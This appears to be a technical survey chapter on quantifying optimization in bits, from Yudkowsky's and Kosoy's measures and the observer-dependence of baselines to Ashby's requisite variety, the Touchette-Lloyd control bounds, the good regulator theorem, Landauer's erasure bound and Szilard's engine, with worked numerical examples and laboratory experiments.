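The sender and receiver have to agree on a code in advance. Suppose theirs takes 5 bits to say "all heads", 10 bits to state a minimum number of heads, and 32 bits to spell out an arbitrary sequence (30 for the flips and 2 to indicate that a sequence follows).

| Result of 30 flips | Target named afterwards | Score (bits) | Cost of stating it | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
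| Random-looking order | That exact order | 30 | 32 | −2 |
| 27 heads | 27 heads or more | 17.9 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 30 heads | All heads | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The number in the first row is high because one order has to be singled out from about a billion. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes this point with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that comes from a simple equation. Describing the whole set takes few bits, but describing where to find one swirl in it takes more.

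Subtracting L(T) lets an observer look for targets after seeing the outcome and rarely be fooled. If no statement in the code is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−L(T) over all targets is at most 1. A target with a net saving of at least k bits has a default probability of at most 2^−k × 2^−L(T). The chance that a random outcome falls into *any* such target is at most the sum of these bounds, which is at most 2^−k. For the 27 heads, that is about one in 230.

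The test can still miss a real optimizer. If somebody wanted exactly that random-looking order, perhaps because it encodes a password, the net saving is still −2 bits. Seeing the same order again in the next 30 flips would help reveal the optimizer, because one 32-bit description would then account for all 60 flips. Yudkowsky calls a positive net saving like this an "epistemic profit".

The 30 heads raise the opposite problem, since a coin with two heads saves 25 bits but optimizes nothing. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no equally good description leaves out optimization. The coin fails this condition because "the coin always lands heads" is as short as "the coin wants to land heads". Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can disturb it and can't predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict where it will end up.

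One could also change the baseline so that simple outcomes are more likely by default. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the best solutions to many problems tend to be simple under certain circumstances. Coincidences between the solutions to different problems are then less surprising than a random baseline suggests. If all heads has a default probability of 2^−5 instead of 2^−30, its score is 5 bits, the same as its description length, so there is no excess to explain.

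### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines a system's "telos" as, roughly, the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest goal that explains that behaviour. A machine that overcomes every obstacle to making paperclips has a very large telos, because its behaviour is very complex but its goal is simple. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its goal of giving the right answers is about as complex as its behaviour.

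Contrived goals don't shorten the description. The goal of doing exactly what the system does takes as many bits to state as the behaviour itself, plus a constant. A goal that every behaviour satisfies takes few bits to state, but the essay also counts the bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all those the goal allows.

A more serious difficulty is that a short program can try every possible action and choose the best. Perfect chess would then be barely more complex than the rules of chess and the wish to win, even though such a program would need an absurd amount of time. (This doesn't follow if, as in the telos essay, the agent's ideal predictions are ones that no computer can calculate exactly.) Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, deals with this by also charging for computing time and memory. Let C be this broader complexity, U a utility function and ζ a set of beliefs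 about the world. Kosoy's measure of a policy π is then

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [min C(π′) − C(U) − D(ζ)]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and ζ. D(ζ) is a penalty on the beliefs ζ, which Kosoy measures by their KL divergence from a standard prior that favours simple worlds.

Suppose the simplest policy that plays chess as well as a given program has a complexity of 1,000. If the goal has a complexity of 100 and the beliefs 150, then g is at least 750. The random-looking coin and the coin with two heads both get about zero, because each one's target is as complex as the simplest way to produce it, so one formula covers both of Yudkowsky's conditions. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as their default probability. It also tolerates mistakes, whereas Telos requires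 behaviour that is exactly optimal for the goal, so a single wasted paperclip could rule out the simple explanation.

Penalizing complexity doesn't always identify one goal. A system that always takes the best action for U behaves exactly like one that always takes the worst action for −U, and the second description is only a few bits longer. Armstrong has argued on such grounds that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Kosoy's measure avoids this ambiguity by considering only systems that maximize. Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent behaviour nearly determines its goal, but later thought the formal statement was probably false as written and might need revising.

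Other measures leave the choice to the observer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a score that applies to a known utility function, a class of possible utility functions or a set of variables that the goal might concern. An observer who leaves out the variable that the goal concerns may find no goal.

Complexity itself depends on a language. *Other Theoretical Objections to the Occam Thesis* summarizes an argument by Mario Bunge from 1963 that the complexity of a theory depends entirely on the language that expresses it. For a single short object, this is correct. One can invent a language with a one-bit name for the random-looking order above, and the coin then appears to save 29 bits. The usual reply is that for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

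|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c is roughly the length of a program that translates between them and doesn't depend on x. But if the translator takes 200 bits, this guarantees nothing about 30 coin flips. It becomes useful for a million flips, where 200 bits hardly matter.

### Ways of grouping outcomes

Flint suggested measuring optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin of attraction. A commenter objected that adding dummy dimensions can make the basin as large as you like. The valley with eight zones scores 3 bits by this measure. If the description of the system also includes ten switches that return to "off" every second, the basin has 8 × 2^10 configurations and the target set still has one, so the score rises to 13 bits.

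A preference for simple descriptions gets rid of imaginary switches. The commenter's other example, which resembles Armstrong's printer, is harder because the extra configurations are real. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero scores 32 bits if the variable occupies 32 bits of memory, but 64 if it occupies 64. The commenter hoped different observers could at least agree to within a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity, but suspected this might be impossible.

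The metal bar seems to qualify as an optimizing system because its temperature evens out, but its measured optimization power depends on what one counts. Suppose the bar's two halves share 100 packets of heat, and the target is any split between 40–60 and 60–40. Of the 101 possible splits, 21 are in the target, which gives 2.3 bits. It is also correct to count the ways of assigning each individual packet to a half. Of these, 96% are in the target, which gives 0.05 bits. With a million packets and the same proportions, the first figure is still 2.3 bits and the second is practically zero.

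Armstrong noticed a related problem with the default distribution. If we say that eight outcomes would be equally likely without a system S, those outcomes are in worlds that don't contain S, while the outcome S brings about is in a world that does. To compare them, we have to treat the worlds as the same "apart from S", and it is unclear what this means if S has large effects.

The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes an example where the matching is easy. Without a tidying robot, a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. This works because "tidy" describes the floor and leaves out the robot. If the outcome were "a tidy room with a robot in it", its probability without the robot would be zero and the score would be infinite. The robot and its wheel marks are easy to leave out of the description, but if a system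 rebuilt a city to suit its purposes, there may be no obvious way to describe the result without including the system.

### Forgetting the agent

Another problem with a baseline taken from an observer's beliefs is that the observer may already expect the optimizer to succeed. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, one could instead use a baseline in which the driver picks a direction at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three directions at each, and five routes reach the airport in time, the score is log₂(3^10/5), or about 13.5 bits.

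Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, points out that this baseline differs from Yudkowsky's actual beliefs. Yudkowsky believes his friend knows the way, so he expects to reach the airport whichever turns they take. If he is 99% sure of this, the arrival scores only 0.01 bits. To get the higher figure, he has to forget the friend's purpose and keep everything else he knows. It isn't obvious how much to forget. If he also forgot that the friend can drive, he would expect the car to crash, and if he forgot the friend altogether, he would expect it to stay parked.

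Demski suspects that any general procedure for this selective forgetting would need to detect agents in order to know what to forget. If so, the measure can be used to check an agent that someone has already found, but not to find one.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant suggested a way to avoid imagined worlds. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets up the same room again and records what happens without it. This is an improvement because it replaces the observer's beliefs with observed frequencies. But the experimenter still has to know to remove the robot, which is Demski's point. "The same room" also needs a definition. If the two rooms matched in every detail and the world were deterministic, the room without the robot would end up the same way every time, and a tidy room would score either zero or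 infinity. A figure like 11 bits requires some variation between the rooms, and the experimenter decides how much to allow.

The observer's own abilities also affect the baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason many people said AI had made no progress. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue might count its creation as one achievement, while an observer who uses random moves as the baseline would give it a new score for every game it wins.

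### Patterns that depend on a point of view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work offers an alternative to concluding from these choices that optimization exists only in the observer's mind. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's view that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that one can recognize only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. Whether the strategy works is a matter of fact. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a mathematical version, which treats a system as if it were trying to make some goal event as probable as possible.

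Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being from the workings of the brain, without needing the intentional stance. If a friend is driving to the airport and a road is closed, the friend takes another and still gets there. A mind that tracked every atom could work this out separately for each of a thousand possible closures, but knowing the friend's destination is enough to predict the arrival in every case. This seems a good reason to regard the goal as real, even if such a mind could do without it. It doesn't settle how many bits of optimization to assign to the friend, because the score can vary with the baseline.

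Physicists and philosophers have a similar dispute about entropy. The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that the large-scale states of thermodynamics reflect our uncertainty about the microscopic details. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that ice cubes would then melt because we become more uncertain about them, which seems wrong. Another participant answered that an ice cube has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about it, and hoped to define objective optimization as a reduction in complexity. Complexity may work for entropy, but this is a poor definition of optimization, because a machine built to shuffle cards does its job by raising the complexity of the deck.

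Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, defends the objective view of entropy with the example of a machine that records the positions of gas molecules in order to sort them. Its free memory limits how much more sorting it can do, and an outsider's opinion about the memory's contents shouldn't change this limit. Kolmogorov complexity gives the memory a definite information content once a programming language is chosen. On this view, the limit seems to depend on the observer because the observer's knowledge is a physical relation between two objects. Someone who learns what is in the memory has a physical record of it, and could use that record to help clear the memory.

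Even this account requires a way of grouping microscopic states. The choice of grouping isn't completely free, because the present group must be enough to give the probabilities of the next one, without knowledge of earlier groups. Many arbitrary groupings fail this condition. Disagreements between observers' languages also matter less for entropy, because changes in entropy can be so large. Melting a 20-gram ice cube adds about 2.5 × 10^24 bits, so a disagreement of a few thousand bits makes no difference. Most of the worked examples of optimization involve fewer than a hundred bits, where such a disagreement could completely change the result.

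### Comparisons that survive a change of observer

Two observers who share a preference ordering will never rank two outcomes in opposite orders by Yudkowsky's formula, even if they assume different default distributions. X7 scores at least as high as X6 under any default distribution, because every outcome at least as good as X7 is also at least as good as X6. The size of the gap between their scores depends on the distribution.

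For different targets, the result depends on how far apart the observers' baselines are. If their default probabilities for each outcome never differ by more than a factor of r, no score differs by more than log₂ r bits, and the gap between two scores changes by at most twice that. With r = 8, the friend's 13.5 bits could become 10.5 and the robot's 11 bits could become 14, reversing their order. A lead of 100 bits could not be reversed. But if one observer considers an outcome impossible and the other considers it only unlikely, r is infinite and a lead of any size could be reversed. If the measure penalizes complexity, differences between languages have the same effect, with the translation constant c in place of log₂ r.

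The results of interventions depend less on the observer's choices. Once observers agree on which component to freeze and which variables to track, Bostock's thermostat scores 3.04 bits in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the units cancel out. Observers can also agree that a ball returns to the bottom of the valley after a push, even if one divides the valley into eight zones and the other into eight thousand. That choice would, however, change the number of bits for the valley from 3 to about 13.

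Observers who disagree about the goal have much less in common. One may regard a chess program as a strong player trying to win, and another as a very poor player trying to lose. They can agree on every move the program makes and the result of every experiment, yet score it at opposite ends of the scale.

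## How information limits control

The actions a system can take and the information it has about its surroundings limit how well it can pursue any goal an observer assigns to it. W. Ross Ashby published a law about these limits in 1956, and later work has restated and extended it using quantities measured in bits.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. One of Ashby's tables has three disturbances and three responses:

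| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator can always get outcome a by responding to 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it could only use α, all three outcomes would occur.

The law assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome, so with three responses, at most three disturbances can share an outcome. Ten disturbances therefore leave at least 10/3 different outcomes, which means at least four. In general,

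number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

For example, suppose gusts of wind push a pointer between 0 and 9 places to the right from position 0, and the regulator can push it back by 0, 1 or 2 places. The regulator can bring the pointer to position 0 after a gust of 0, 1 or 2 places, to position 3 after a gust of 3, 4 or 5, and to position 6 after a gust of 6, 7 or 8. A gust of 9 still leaves the pointer at 7, 8 or 9.

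The entropy form replaces the condition on columns with a weaker one. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. If someone who knows the response is at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, then

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

If the disturbance fully determines the response, I(D;R) equals H(R), and the bound takes Ashby's usual form, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Suppose the ten gusts are equally likely and the regulator doesn't push back against the strongest. The disturbances then have an entropy of 3.32 bits and the responses 1.57 bits, so H(E) must be at least 1.75 bits, and its actual value is 1.90 bits.

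Because of the term I(D;R), a large choice of responses is useless without information about which to use. One of Ashby's exercises describes a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million that complete regulation would require.

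Ashby stressed that no invention can overturn the law, because it is a fact about tables and not about machines. But its assumption often fails in the regulator's favour. A tortoise's shell reduces all kinds of blows to almost nothing without any response from the tortoise, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, includes such passive protection as a term K:

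V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If the same outcome can appear twice in a column, K is 1 bit, and ten disturbances with three responses may leave only two outcomes.

### The value of a bit of information

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that observes the system with one that does not. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, C the action and X′ the state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller acts without observing X, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller's action depends on X. The bound is

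ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any permitted action can produce from *any* starting distribution.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a short proof. Once a closed-loop controller has settled on an action, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that faces only the states leading to that action. The action can reduce the entropy of those states by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over actions gives

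H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open

Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Therefore

ΔH_closed ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open = I(X;C) + ΔH_open

Suppose a controller can only keep or flip a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both actions are reversible, and neither reduces the entropy if the controller acts without seeing the bit. A controller that sees the bit can flip it only when it is 1. The bit then always ends as 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

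If the controller can also reset the bit to 0 whatever its value, an open-loop controller can remove the whole bit of entropy by always resetting. Observing the bit then has no further benefit.

| Permitted actions | Reduction without observing | Reduction with a perfect sensor | Bound with a perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, flip | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Keep, flip, reset | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

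The bound in the second row exceeds the entropy available to remove. The amount of information a task requires therefore depends on the permitted actions.

A controller that uses information badly can also increase entropy. Suppose a controller can only keep or flip a bit, and flips it whenever its sensor reads 1. The sensor is wrong a quarter of the time. If the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the sensor provides 0.19 bits of information, and the controller removes 0.19 bits of entropy. But if the bit already starts as 0 nine times out of ten, the same policy leaves it at 0 only three times out of four. The sensor still provides 0.07 bits of information, yet the entropy rises by 0.34 bits.

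In such cases, the controller can do better by responding less strongly. Suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one degree, and the thermometer's own error is just as large. The thermometer then provides half a bit of information. Correcting by the full reading replaces the room's error with the thermometer's, so nothing improves. Correcting by half the reading removes half a bit of entropy, the most the bound allows when the controller can only shift the temperature.

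Controlling a chaotic system can require a constant supply of information. Small differences grow in such a system, so every available action may increase its entropy. If even the best action adds λ bits per step, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the entropy from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a standard chaotic equation with a controller that made small adjustments near an unstable resting point. The controller held the system there from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

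### Optimization at a distance

A further limit applies between an action and its distant effects. In a sequel to *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth proved that bits of optimization can only be lost along the way. Let A be the optimizer's actions, which affect M₁, which affects M₂, and so on. Let p be the distribution of each variable under some reference behaviour and q its actual distribution. Wentworth measures optimization by the KL divergence D(q‖p) and shows that

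D(q‖p) for Mᵢ₊₁ ≤ D(q‖p) for Mᵢ

The proof writes the divergence for the pair (Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) in two ways. It equals the divergence for Mᵢ alone, because Mᵢ₊₁ depends on Mᵢ in the same way in both cases. It also equals the divergence for Mᵢ₊₁ plus a term that is never negative.

For example, suppose an optimizer always sends a 1 and the reference behaviour is a coin toss, so its message carries 1 bit of optimization. If the message then passes through relay stations that each flip it 10% of the time, 0.53 bits are left after one station and 0.32 after two.

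One commenter applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. Anything a player can reliably bring about in an hour must have a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000 under random key presses. Another commenter objected that a game without a player receives no key presses. With no key presses as the reference, any key press has infinite divergence, and the theorem sets no limit.

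The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the effects. Suppose someone sends a server 100 characters of code, each from an alphabet of 64, and the code starts a superintelligent AI that rearranges the world. Random typing would produce the same code with probability 2^−600, so the new world counts as at most 600 bits of optimization by the sender. Wentworth accepts this and replies that the sender can't freely choose what the AI will aim for, because specifying a target would take more bits. This calculation counts the server and everything else the code relies on as part of the default.

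### How much one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth also conjectured that observing k more bits lets a system perform at most k more bits of optimization. Here he measured optimization differently. The system receives a random goal G, makes an observation O and acts, which leads to an outcome Y. Its optimization, in bits, is the largest mutual information I(G;Y) that any policy can achieve. Like empowerment, this measure reflects how many different outcomes the system could bring about on demand.

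The conjecture holds in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the action and a hidden coin toss differ, and 0 if they match. Without seeing the coin, the system has no influence on the outcome. If it sees the coin, it can produce whichever outcome its goal requires, so observing one bit gives it one bit of control over the outcome.

An example with a password refutes the conjecture. Suppose an action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password, and the message gets through only if the guess is right. The system achieves about a billionth of a bit on average without the password, and a million bits with it. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) concludes that a single bit can unlock "arbitrarily many". If the password is one bit and the message is N bits, a guess succeeds half the time, so learning the password raises the average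 from about N/2 to N, and N has no upper limit.

The gain is still limited in proportion to what the system could do before. A system that cannot observe O can guess it and act on the guess. If O has m possible values, the best guess secures at least 1/m of the bits that observing would provide, less at most one bit because the outcome may not reveal whether the guess was right. Hence

bits with observation ≤ m × (bits without observation + 1)

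Each further bit of observation doubles m, so this limit grows exponentially.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound holds even in cases like the password, where a little information allows a much larger reduction in entropy. Suppose a million switches are in random positions behind a door with a 50-bit combination lock, and a lever inside turns them all off. Someone without the combination can hardly reduce the entropy at all, while someone who knows it can remove a million bits. The bound allows this because ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions, including one in which the lock has a particular, known combination. For that distribution, an open-loop controller could dial the combination and pull the lever, so ΔH_open is already a million bits.

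The example does conflict with a looser reading of the bound, that each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could *in its actual situation* without that information. The lever matters because it is a reset. If every action were reversible, ΔH_open would be zero, and 50 bits of information could remove at most 50 bits of entropy.

Some readers thought the password was an unfair example because the world as a whole doesn't work like a lock. Others answered that a little knowledge often has a large effect, such as knowing which catalyst to use to make ammonia in the Haber process. One person replied that this is knowledge of natural laws, not of the present state of the world, and that people needed many experiments to acquire it.

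### The good regulator theorem

If control requires information, one might expect a good controller to contain a model of what it controls. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove this, and concludes that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their theorem involves a system with state S, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. They define successful regulation as making the entropy H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum has a response that is a definite function of the system's state:

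R = h(S)

To see why, suppose the regulator's responses to the same state sometimes lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcome by always choosing whichever of these outcomes is more common overall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In one state the regulator tosses a coin between outcomes z1 and z3, and in the other two it always produces z1. The entropy is 0.65 bits, and it would fall to zero if the regulator produced z1 in all three states. Choosing at random between responses that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity.

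The function h may be trivial. With the reset action from the one-bit example, the best regulator can give the same response to every state, which is a deterministic function of the state but hardly a model of it. At the other extreme, a regulator that copies its input also counts as a model under the theorem. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer the state. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says the original paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" Wentworth has seen on a mathematics paper.

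Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. The first lets the regulator see only some evidence about S and changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it first worked out the probability of each state given the evidence and based its response only on those probabilities, but the result doesn't show whether it does this internally.

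The second step adds a memory. Suppose a regulator sees the morning's clouds, which indicate either a 60% or an 80% chance of rain. In the afternoon it can no longer see them, but it learns which bet is on offer. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain exceeds 70%, the regulator has to remember which kind of morning it was. Now suppose that for any two different sets of probabilities, some possible bet separates them in this way. If the regulator stores as little as it can without playing worse, its memory must encode the probabilities of the states and nothing else. This is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. The result resembles that of Richens and colleagues, who recovered probabilities from an agent's choices between bets, but it concerns what the agent stores. It holds only if the regulator plays optimally and has a reason to save memory.

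Wentworth was unsure whether the first step would also work for entropy, because the best response to one piece of evidence can then depend on the responses to others. Harwood later proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that it does, even if the outcome depends partly on chance. Harwood notes that this theorem, too, is about behaviour and not internal structure. One commenter replied that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. Conant and Ashby had considered devices that only react to errors inferior, because an error has to occur first. They contrast such devices with a cow in an icy wind, whose skin detects the cold and whose blood temperature then rises without falling first.

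Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also doubt that the original theorem generalizes easily, since artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, they prove instead that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model of its environment. The model may be trivial, which is how they explain the apparent counterexamples. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence about what an agent contains, and it again depends on an observer.

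### Lower entropy is not a better outcome

Entropy ignores the preference ordering, so by Conant and Ashby's standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 177°C (350°F) regulates better than one that lets the room vary between 18 and 21°C. Harwood, who takes the example from Daniel Scholten, treats low entropy as necessary or desirable for a regulator, but not sufficient. For some goals, it is not even necessary. Suppose X6 and X7 are both preferred to X0, and one action makes X0 certain while another leads to X6 or X7 with equal probability. The first action leaves no entropy and the second leaves 1 bit, but the second is better under any utilities that fit the ordering.

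Touchette and Lloyd write that control requires more than limiting entropy. Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the bound to a wider class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies information theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

The same bit of information can serve opposite goals. Suppose a controller learns whether the state is in the upper half (X4 to X7) or the lower half (X0 to X3) of the eight equally likely outcomes, and can either leave it alone or swap the halves. With this one bit, it can ensure that the state always ends in the upper half, which removes 1 bit of entropy and raises the expected utility from 3.5 to 5.5. It could instead send every state to the lower half, which also removes 1 bit of entropy but lowers the expected utility to 1.5.

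## The energy cost of optimization

A controller can bring many possible states to one without violating the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall on average. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a switch. The world will survive if the switch is at 1 and perish if it is at 0, and nobody knows which it is. Forcing the switch to 1 removes one bit of entropy from it, so at least one bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space and matters to nobody. Total physical entropy hasn't fallen, but the part of the world that matters to someone is now in the right state.

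We can represent the waste heat by a second bit, which is certain to start at 1. The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so two different starting states can't turn into the same final state. Swapping the two bits obeys this rule, and it leaves the switch at 1 and the second bit with the switch's unknown value. But if someone wanted the second bit to be 1 just as much, the swap would achieve nothing, because both before and after it, one bit is certain to be 1 and the other has an even chance. Yudkowsky concludes that the second law would rule out optimization if we didn't care more about the things we plan to change than about our waste heat. We can still have preferences about every variable, since someone who cares about both bits but more about the switch gains from the swap.

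Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of one part of the world. It can release heat into the surroundings. It can record the original state in its own memory, which then holds the entropy. Or, if it already has such a record, it can use that without anything else having to gain entropy. For example, an agent that knows a switch is at 0 can flip it.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit from a memory at temperature T releases at least

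kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, explain where the minimum of kT ln 2 comes from. A memory that is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 reduces its entropy to zero, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them. An unreliable reset can release less heat. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 0.19 kT for p = 0.8, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect reset.

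The bound applies to any operation whose output doesn't determine its input, such as an AND gate, which gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs. But computing itself need not release heat. As *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) recounts, Landauer embedded the AND gate in a larger, reversible gate, which loses no information. The extra information takes up memory, however, and erasing it later does release heat. Daniel C adds that an agent can compress a record before erasing it if the record has a pattern. Erasing a million bits that a short program can reproduce could therefore release far less heat than erasing a million random bits.

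### Szilard's engine

If forgetting costs energy, knowing something can supply it. Leo Szilard showed this in 1929 with an imaginary engine, which Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe step by step:

1. A box at temperature T contains a gas of one molecule.
2. The operator inserts a partition that divides the box into equal halves.
3. The operator measures which half the molecule is in, and so gains one bit.
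4. The operator lets the molecule slowly push the partition into the empty half, until the gas fills the whole box again.

A gas of one molecule has pressure kT/V, so doubling its volume yields

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

of work. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, and the gas ends as it started. But the operator, whom physicists call Maxwell's demon, still has a record of the measurement. By Landauer's bound, erasing it uses up the whole gain.

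Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a general limit on the work W that feedback can extract at a single temperature:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, which is the energy available for work at that temperature, and I is the information gained from the measurement, in nats. If I is zero, the inequality reduces to the ordinary second law. Like the Touchette–Lloyd bound on entropy, the inequality adds an information term to the limit that holds without feedback.

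Suppose the sensor in Szilard's engine is wrong a quarter of the time, so it provides 0.13 nats (0.19 bits) of information. If the operator always moved the partition all the way, a wrong reading would require compressing the molecule into zero volume, which takes infinite work. The best policy is to stop when the side that supposedly contains the molecule takes up three quarters of the box. This yields 0.13 kT of work on average, which is the most that this amount of information allows.

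Physicists long disagreed about which of the demon's steps must use energy to offset this work. Szilard and Léon Brillouin thought it was the measurement, while Charles Bennett argued that measuring need not use any energy but erasing the memory must. Sagawa and Ueda showed that the work needed for either step can be arbitrarily small if the memory's states have different free energies, but the two steps together need at least kT·I. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing an asymmetric memory took less than kT ln 2. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) criticizes the derivation of the feedback inequality for relying on restrictive assumptions about the feedback process, and offers inequalities that don't need them.

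### Experiments near the limit

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, turned information into energy in the laboratory. They fixed a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres wide, to a glass surface so that the pair could rotate in liquid. An electric field acted like a spiral staircase, on which a full turn upwards took about 1.1 kT of energy. Molecules knocked the beads up and down the stairs at random, but more often down.

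Every 44 milliseconds, a camera recorded the beads' angle. If the angle was in a chosen range, a computer switched the field so that peaks became valleys, and the beads tended to fall into the next valley up. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and switching, the beads climbed the stairs, but with a long delay they went down. At the shortest delay, each measurement supplied 0.22 nats, and the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the field put in as work, which is 28% of the maximum. The camera and computer used far more energy than the beads gained.

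Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's bound in work first published in 2012. They stored one bit in the position of a silica bead, two micrometres wide, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps in water. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the "0" trap, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasure released less heat on average, and their fit approached 0.72 kT for very slow erasure, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. Some individual runs released less than this minimum, and a few even absorbed heat, because the bound only limits the average.

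The erasure was imperfect because the bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising, and at most about 95% of runs ended in the correct trap. The researchers averaged the heat only over runs in which the drag had brought the bead to the correct side. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) counts the first test as partial erasure, and uses computer-controlled forces on a particle instead.

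More recent experiments use a tiny vibrating beam, or cantilever, as the memory. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, report that slow erasure of such a memory reaches the bound to within 1%. Faster erasure costs more. With the duration τ in vibration periods of just under a millisecond, the average work was roughly

kT (ln 2 + 4.2/τ)

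for slow erasures, which gives about 1.1 kT for ten periods. When the duration was shorter than the two periods or so that the cantilever needs to settle, the standard method cost even more than this formula predicts and often left the wrong bit. Barros and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever. Its methods kept the failure rate between 0.1% and 1% at speeds where the standard method broke down.

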